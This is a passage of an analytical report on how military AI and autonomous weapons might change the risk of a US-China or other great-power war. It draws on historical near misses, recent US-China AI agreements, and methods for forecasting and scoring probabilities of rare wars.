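The US military is creating organisations for autonomous warfare. On 21 April 2026, General Francis Donovan ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command within Southern Command, according to U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* explains that the new command will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed systems against drug cartels and after natural disasters.

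On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs congressional approval (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

The regional command seems unlikely to add much to the risk of a great-power war, because its main opponents are cartels. The national command would matter more, since it would supply machines to the forces that face China and Russia. Its effect on the risk will depend on whether those machines are allowed to fire without approval.

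### Iran's 2019 shoot-down of a US drone

On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. A crew on the ground was flying it. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace.

Trump approved strikes on Iranian military sites and then cancelled them. He wrote that a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. US officials told reporters that the United States had carried out a cyberattack instead.

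The case supports the finding from wargames that governments respond with more restraint when they lose a drone than when they lose a crew. Events six months later fit the same pattern. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Two days later the United States bombed an Iran-backed militia, and within days it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Protesters had attacked the US embassy in Baghdad between the two strikes, so the contractor's death was not the only difference from the drone case.

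But the drone may also have made the 2019 clash more likely. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a nearby US patrol aircraft with 35 people on board. If that is true, Iran fired at the drone partly because nobody was in it. Trump's first decision also shows that losing a machine can bring countries close to a wider fight.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarms. Relations were already tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

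The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar detected no missiles.

Petrov could not launch missiles himself. If he had confirmed the alarm, Soviet commanders and political leaders would still have had to believe it and order a nuclear strike before it became clear that no missiles were arriving. So his decision removed one cause of a possible war, but we can't tell how likely that war was.

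A system that combined satellite and radar data might have rejected the alarm by itself. Petrov's doubts about the machine were useful because they led him to look for other evidence. By contrast, some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly made the mistake of trusting the software to find errors for them.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an air-defence system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in eleven days.

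On 23 March the software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal did not work, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery's system misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, and the battery fired, killing the pilot. By later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that in automatic mode the battery would then fire by itself.

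The US Army credited its Patriots with shooting down nine Iraqi missiles in the same war. By that count, two of the eleven targets they destroyed, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, the error rate was one in a million. Both rates describe the same two accidents, which killed three people.

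Neither accident led to a conflict, because the United States had shot down its own aircraft and a close ally's. A rival would have had more reason to suspect an attack. Still, an accidental shoot-down between enemies does not always widen a war. In July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Two weeks after the shoot-down, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

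### How to read a near miss

People can draw different conclusions from the same near misses. Someone who counts the dangerous incidents may conclude that war is likely sooner or later, while someone who notices that they all ended without war may conclude that the safeguards work.

The annual risk of war from such incidents is roughly their yearly frequency multiplied by the chance that a given incident leads to war. If there have been n near misses and no war, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) for the chance that the next one leads to war. The table applies this to a hypothetical forty-year period.

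| Near misses in forty years | Chance that the next leads to war | Resulting annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5% |

Counting near misses adds little to an estimate of annual risk based only on the years without a war. The more near misses there are without a war, the lower the estimated chance that each one leads to war, so the annual risk hardly changes. Applying Laplace's rule directly to forty years without a war gives 2.4%, about the same as for 20 or 100 near misses.

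How close each incident came to war is more informative, but it is very hard to estimate. Suppose that after the 1983 alarm, a different officer would have had a 50% chance of confirming it, his commanders a 20% chance of believing him, and the leadership a 10% chance of launching. The chance of nuclear war would then have been 1% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). If all three chances were 50%, it would have been 12.5%. Historians can only infer how the Soviet command would have reacted from studying how it worked.

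The record of near misses is also biased. Governments keep some of them secret, which makes the risk look lower than it was, but people who describe a crisis have reasons to exaggerate how close it came to disaster. We also can't learn much about false alarms that cause nuclear wars, because few historians would survive to study them.

The most useful detail in these cases for judging AI's effect is how much time people had to decide. Trump had hours in 2019, Petrov had minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. If AI shortens decision times, incidents will be more likely to lead to war than they were in the past. AI could also reduce the number of incidents if it identifies aircraft and missiles more reliably.

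### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a broader promise. If the agreement covers only the decision to launch, either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles. The 1983 false alarm came from a warning system, so human control of the launch decision would not have prevented it.

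In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to further talks and to a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next round was due by November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were establishing the channel, but he did not say it was ready to use.

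The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may deal more with computer systems than with weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other.

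Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes him giving a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a general could order an operation and leave autonomous weapons to choose every target. It might not cover an unmanned boat that fired on a Chinese vessel during a routine patrol, although a flash war could begin that way.

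VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. China's news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin did sign up to a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985.

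Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is one. If the boarding had gone ahead, a warning channel might have let the United States explain the mistake before China responded. A channel would help little while two automated systems were exchanging fire within seconds, but it could still help the governments decide whether to stop after that exchange.

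## Combining the evidence, and the limits of probabilities for rare wars

Estimating how much AI adds to the chance of a great-power war requires the probability of war without AI (P0) and the risk ratio (r). The historical record gives some guidance on P0. Theory, experiments and recent conflicts give reasons to think r is above or below 1, but they don't supply a value.

### An illustrative estimate

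The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses three values for the chance of a great-power war within ten years if AI did not exist: 18%, 10% and 5%. The 18% comes from the historical average of two such wars a century. The 10% is close to the results of Laplace's rule and Clare's two hypotheses. The 5% suits someone who is nearly sure that the risk fell sharply after 1945.

The ratios are guesses. If AI doubled the chance of war in crises that make up a tenth of the risk, the ratio would be 1.1, and if those crises made up half of the risk, it would be 1.5. Halving the chance in crises that make up a fifth of the risk would give 0.9. The table gives the chance of war with AI's effect included, followed by the percentage points that AI adds, P0 × (r − 1).

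| Ten-year chance of war without AI | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% (−0.5) | 5.5% (+0.5) | 7.5% (+2.5) |
| 10% | 9% (−1) | 11% (+1) | 15% (+5) |
| 18% | 16.2% (−1.8) | 19.8% (+1.8) | 27% (+9) |

The added risk runs from −1.8 to +9 percentage points and depends most on the ratio r, which determines whether AI adds risk at all. Raising r from 1.1 to 1.5 makes the added risk five times as large, while raising P0 from 5% to 18% makes it 3.6 times as large. But P0 has more influence on the total chance of war, which rises by only two-thirds between the lowest ratio and the highest.

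To get a single figure, a forecaster has to decide how likely each value of each input is. Suppose she gives the middle value of each input a weight of 50% and the outer values 25% each. The average P0 is then 10.75% and the average r is 1.15, so AI adds about 1.6 percentage points. If she moved half the weight from r = 1.1 to r = 1.5, the average r would be 1.25 and AI would add about 2.7 points. The evidence doesn't rule out either set of weights.

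Multiplying the two averages also assumes that P0 and r are unrelated. If nuclear deterrence is the main reason great powers have not fought, P0 is low, but AI that threatened nuclear forces could greatly increase the risk of war, so a low P0 would go with a high r. With the original weights, pairing 5% with 1.5 and 18% with 0.9 reduces the added risk from 1.6 points to 0.7. The opposite pairing, 5% with 0.9 and 18% with 1.5, raises it to 2.6.

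Ratios outside the table matter too, even if unlikely. If P0 is 10%, a ratio of 3 would add 20 percentage points. A 5% chance of that ratio therefore adds 1 point to the average, as much as a ratio of 1.1 would if it were certain.

The estimate can also start from a current forecast. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035. AI's part of that is 15% × (1 − 1/r), which is 1.4 percentage points if r is 1.1 and 5 points if r is 1.5. Both results are close to the middle row of the table, but they support the estimate only weakly because they use the same guessed values of r.

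### Longer chains of probabilities

A forecaster might try to avoid guessing r by breaking a route to war into steps and estimating each one. For an accidental war between American and Chinese machines in the next ten years, she might give:

- 50% that both countries deploy autonomous weapons near each other with permission to fire
- 20% that these weapons then exchange fire by accident
- 20% that one government treats the exchange as a deliberate attack
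- 25% that the fighting becomes a war

Multiplying these invented numbers gives a 0.5% chance of war by this route alone. The total chance that AI causes a war must also include other routes. For example, a false intelligence report could start one, as could a government's fear of losing its nuclear submarines. If there were five other routes, all independent and each with a 0.5% chance, the total would be about 3%. Leaving out a route amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and forecasters are especially likely to miss routes that involve new technology.

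Adding detail to a forecast can lower the estimated probability even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the forecaster splits the last step into three: the two governments fail to agree on a ceasefire, one strikes the other's bases, and the other strikes back. If she gives each a 50% chance, which may seem generous, the chance of all three is 12.5%. That is half her original figure for the step, and it lowers the chance of war by this route to 0.25%.

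Treating steps as independent is a more serious mistake. Suppose war requires an armed clash, the failure of crisis talks and an order to strike the other side's territory. If relations turn hostile, each has a 60% chance. If relations stay calm, each has a 10% chance. Hostile and calm relations are equally likely, so the overall chance of each step is 35%, and multiplying the three gives:

**0.35³ = 4.3%**

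The right calculation works out each case separately and then averages them:

**0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 10.9%**

The first answer is too low by a factor of about 2.5 because a clash suggests that relations are hostile, which makes the later steps more likely. Each probability in a chain must therefore assume that all the earlier steps have happened. A clash can also make later steps less likely. For example, a frightening accident might make both governments more careful, and multiplying the overall probabilities would then overstate the risk.

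Forecasters have similar trouble when they combine risk over many years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, studied this with Karvetski and colleagues in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). They give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. People who add the annual risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

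The 63.4% chance of war within a century is right only if the annual risk is known to be 1%. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of war within a century falls to half of 87%, or about 43%. Each peaceful year makes it more likely that the risk is zero, so the years are not independent. Treating them as independent overstates the long-run risk, unlike ignoring the link between hostile relations and the steps to war, which understated it.

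### How to score a forecast of a rare war

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a probability forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

**(f − x)²**

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

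Suppose one forecaster gives a great-power war a 1% chance and another gives it 5%.

| Forecast | Score if no war comes | Score if war comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

If one forecaster gives war a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0024 when no war occurs. Differences on ordinary questions are much larger. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined predictions in geopolitical tournaments scored 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters.

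When no war happens, the lower forecast also scores better, even if the higher one was right. If the true chance of war is 5%, a forecaster who said 1% will outscore one who said 5% in 95% of cases. Over many such cases, the 5% forecaster would score better on average, because the 1% forecaster would lose more in the few wars than he gained in the peaceful years. But there are few cases on which to score forecasts of great-power war.

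For catastrophes, Tetlock and his co-authors recommend the logarithmic score instead. A forecaster who gave an event the probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, and lower scores are again better. If war occurs, the 1% forecaster scores 4.6 and the 5% forecaster 3.0, so the penalty for dismissing the danger is much greater than under the Brier score. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously. But if war does not occur, their scores are 0.01 and 0.05, so the 1% forecaster still does better.

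Waiting for more evidence takes an extremely long time. Suppose one person believes that the annual risk of great-power war is 2% and another believes that it is 1%. Each year with a war doubles the odds in favour of 2%, since such a year is twice as likely if the risk is 2%. Each peaceful year multiplies those odds by 0.98/0.99, which lowers them by about 1%. If the true risk is 2%, an average century has two war years and 98 peaceful ones, so the odds grow by a factor of:

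**2² × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁸ = 1.48**

After a century, the evidence would favour the correct figure by less than 1.5 to 1. At that rate, reaching ten to one would take about 590 years on average. If the true risk were 1%, reaching evidence that strong for 1% would take about 740 years.

For a ratio of 1.1, which would raise an annual risk from 2% to 2.2%, the same calculation gives about 23,000 years. All these periods assume that the risk stays constant, but it would certainly change over so long a time.

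Researchers can check a forecaster's low probabilities much faster if they ask about many unrelated events, such as coups, border clashes and missile tests. Suppose she gives a 5% chance to each of 100 events and none of them happens. If 5% had been right every time, the chance of that result would have been only 0.6%, so she probably overestimates small risks. Such a test would show whether her low probabilities are about right in general, but she might still be wrong about great-power war.

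### Whether AI caused the war

A war between great powers would not by itself show how much AI had contributed to it. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, discussed the difficulty of defining AI risk in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

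A forecast's resolution criteria can define war well enough to establish whether one took place, but they cannot readily establish whether it would have happened without AI. The facts that would help are also likely to be secret. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, warns that even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to check if the necessary information is not public.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score forecasters on such questions. One of its motivating scenarios is a great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons, in which automated weapons help to kill at least 600 million people. The method, reciprocal scoring, randomly assigns skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score the teams within days, even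 if the question is about 2050 or a hypothetical that will never happen.

Researchers could therefore use reciprocal scoring to estimate r. The rules would have to prevent the teams from colluding or submitting an obvious round number, so that their best strategy would be to work out the most plausible answer.

However, reciprocal scoring rewards a team for agreeing with the other team, and both may be wrong. If all the forecasters misunderstood how Chinese commanders would use autonomous weapons, they could still score well. Karger and his co-authors call the method a silver standard and would credit it only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict outcomes that people can check.

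They would combine it with clusters of short-range questions about early warning signs. Each sign should be strongly related to the long-range danger but only weakly related to the other signs, so it adds new information. For AI-enabled war, the signs might include accidental attacks by autonomous weapons and changes in how much time officers have to approve a strike. If forecasters chose the right signs, these could show years before a war that the risk was rising.

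### How accurate long-range forecasters have been

The best way to study long-range forecasting would be to collect predictions by several methods and wait. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that this would take at least ten years, so its author looked for past forecasts instead. Many were too imprecise to judge. Writers on the subject also tend to choose a few famous successes or failures that suit their argument.

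Tetlock had a better source in forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, whose outcomes were known by 2022. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, both specialists and other educated people, about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

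Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than other forecasters about new nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a simple rule that predicted the average rate of change for every country, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody knew at the time. On borders and secessions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance, and both groups beat the simple rule.

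Accuracy fell as the time horizon grew, and errors increased about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Still, forecasts 25 years ahead can contain useful information, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock and his colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. They also had dozens of countries to score, whereas each period gives only one yes-or-no result for peace between great powers.

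The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, and Williams and colleagues cite its fifty-year answers. The table gives the averages for all four periods.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' answers are roughly consistent with a constant risk. A 5% chance every ten years comes to 12% over 25 years and 40% over a century, although only 23% over fifty years. The other forecasters were less consistent. A 13% chance every ten years would come to 29% over 25 years and 75% over a century, far above the 18% and 42% they gave. They may have expected the danger to fade, and averaging the answers of people who disagree also makes the average probability rise more slowly over time. But Tetlock and his colleagues found on the other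 questions, too, that people tend to adjust their estimates too little for longer periods.

No one used nuclear weapons in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists earned a better Brier score than the others, 0.01 compared with 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war began before 2007. The specialists would then have scored worse, 0.85 compared with 0.73. A single event would have reversed the ranking, even though the forecasts and the reasons for them were the same.

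The same problem affects the finding that people who thought nuclear deterrence was robust made more accurate forecasts of nuclear war. Their forecasts were more accurate because they gave lower probabilities and no nuclear war occurred. This slightly supports their view, but 25 years without nuclear war is also quite likely if deterrence is fragile.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest recent check of forecasters who have also estimated existential risks. It gave results for 38 of the 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The 38 questions were short-term and covered AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and clean energy.

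Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change prediction, and it did not beat the extended trend.

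The no-change prediction did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that predicted peace between great powers every year would have an excellent record for the same reason, but it would fail to predict a disastrous war. The algorithms' success is therefore a weak reason to ignore forecasters who see a danger of war.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. People who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate how soon armies will rely on it, though a mathematics competition is weak evidence about war. Forecasters also overestimated how quickly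 climate technology would develop.

The institute also tested whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. If the most accurate people had given consistently lower probabilities of catastrophe, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The 38 questions were about the near future, so they might not have revealed a difference in long-range skill. More questions will have answers in 2030.

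Discussion has not resolved the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can change the answer by a much larger factor than any plausible risk ratio. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, the institute asked 912 American college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

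In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers asked for odds instead. They first gave respondents ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of tails on a coin toss, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | How many times lower |
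|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The respondents probably didn't have a definite probability in mind both times. Many probably thought extinction was possible but unlikely, then chose a number that felt small on the scale in front of them. An answer of 1% or 5% feels small on a percentage scale, but 5% feels enormous to someone who has just seen an example of 1 in 10 million.

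The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the examples. Respondents who had just read about lightning and newborn presidents might have given a much lower number even if asked for a percentage. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give one group the same examples as percentages and another group odds with more ordinary examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

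Experts and superforecasters should be less sensitive to wording than the public, because many experts had firm views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the institute tested the change in wording only on the public, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If using odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 100, their 3% chance of extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

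The results show that small probabilities from surveys can depend heavily on the method, but not that the lower answers are right. Karger told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He did not know whether the tournament's figures for extinction were too high or too low.

Tetlock's older surveys had another problem with small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, with an instruction to round down if the probability was closer to zero. Someone who thought nuclear war had a 4% chance would have answered 0%, and someone who thought it had a 6% chance would probably have answered 10%. Zeros made up 65% of the answers to the questions about new nuclear powers and borders. The specialists' average of 5% for nuclear war within ten years isn't precise, because it could come from six people who answered 0% and five who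 answered mostly 10%.

These effects should be weaker for the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years, which most estimates put between about 5% and 20%. People have more practice with probabilities of that size and can compare them with the record of past wars. Estimates of the chance that such a war kills a tenth of humanity, or everyone, are much more vulnerable to these effects.

### Whether to give a number at all

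Some people conclude that nobody should assign a single probability to such an event. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace doubts about probabilities for unique events to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. A war between the United States and China in 2031 would be unique because no earlier war has involved the same leaders, two large nuclear arsenals and armies equipped with AI. It is therefore unclear what its frequency would mean.

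Every war is unique in some way, but so is every patient, and a doctor can still estimate a patient's chance of surviving an operation by looking at similar patients. The difficulty is deciding which wars are similar. Counting all wars between great powers instead of only "general wars" can nearly double the estimated risk.

A better argument against single numbers is that they hide how little we know. The average of 1.6 percentage points from the illustrative table looks like a measurement, but it comes from applying invented weights to guessed ratios. People may repeat it without mentioning those assumptions. Critics usually suggest using ranges, scenarios or decisions that don't depend on a precise probability instead.

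A range such as −1.8 to +9 percentage points represents the uncertainty better than the single figure of 1.6, but it doesn't show which values are more likely. Its ends are also judgements. If the table had included a ratio of 3, the upper end would have been +36 points.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* distinguishes forecasting from foresight, in which planners look for early signs of change and work through scenarios to improve their plans. Imagining how a false intelligence report could lead to war can reveal a missing safeguard, even if nobody knows how likely the war is. It also helps forecasters find routes to war they had left out. But vivid detail can make a scenario seem more probable than it is, even though each added detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as described.

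In robust decision-making, planners look for a policy that works acceptably under many assumptions rather than one that is best under a single estimate. Suppose P0 is 10%. If the great powers agreed to ban all military AI and kept their word, the risk would fall from 15% to 10% if r is 1.5, but rise from 9% to 10% if r is 0.9, because the ban would also remove the benefits of AI. A channel for explaining accidents would do less good than the ban if r is 1.5, but should do little harm if r is 0.9. A government that could not estimate r might sensibly start with the channel.

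The main reply to all these proposals is that people who make decisions rely on probabilities whether or not they state them. Karger makes this argument about debates on existential risk, in which officials assume that a danger is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. Suppose that a great-power war would cost $20 trillion and that a programme could cut the chance of one in the next ten years by a hundredth, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the chance of war is P, the programme's expected benefit is:

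**P × 1% × $20 trillion = P × $200 billion**

If the programme costs $20 billion, it is worth the money only if P is above 10%. Unless other reasons decide the matter, a government's choice to fund or reject it therefore reflects an implicit judgement about whether P is that high. If the government doesn't state a probability, it still makes this judgement, but others will find it harder to examine.

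Words are not a safe substitute for numerical probabilities, because people interpret them differently. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance" of success. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the officer responsible for the phrase meant that the odds were not too good, while Kennedy thought they were favourable. A statement that AI creates a "serious risk" of war could cause the same confusion, since one reader might take it to mean a 2% chance and another 40%.

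The reply shows that a decision implies some judgement about probability, but not necessarily an exact one. If the same programme cost $2 billion, it would be worth the money for any P above 1%. Every total in the illustrative table is well above 1%, so the government could decide without choosing among them. At $20 billion, the answer depends on which part of the table is right, so the government would need to weigh the possibilities, even though nobody could check its weights within a lifetime.
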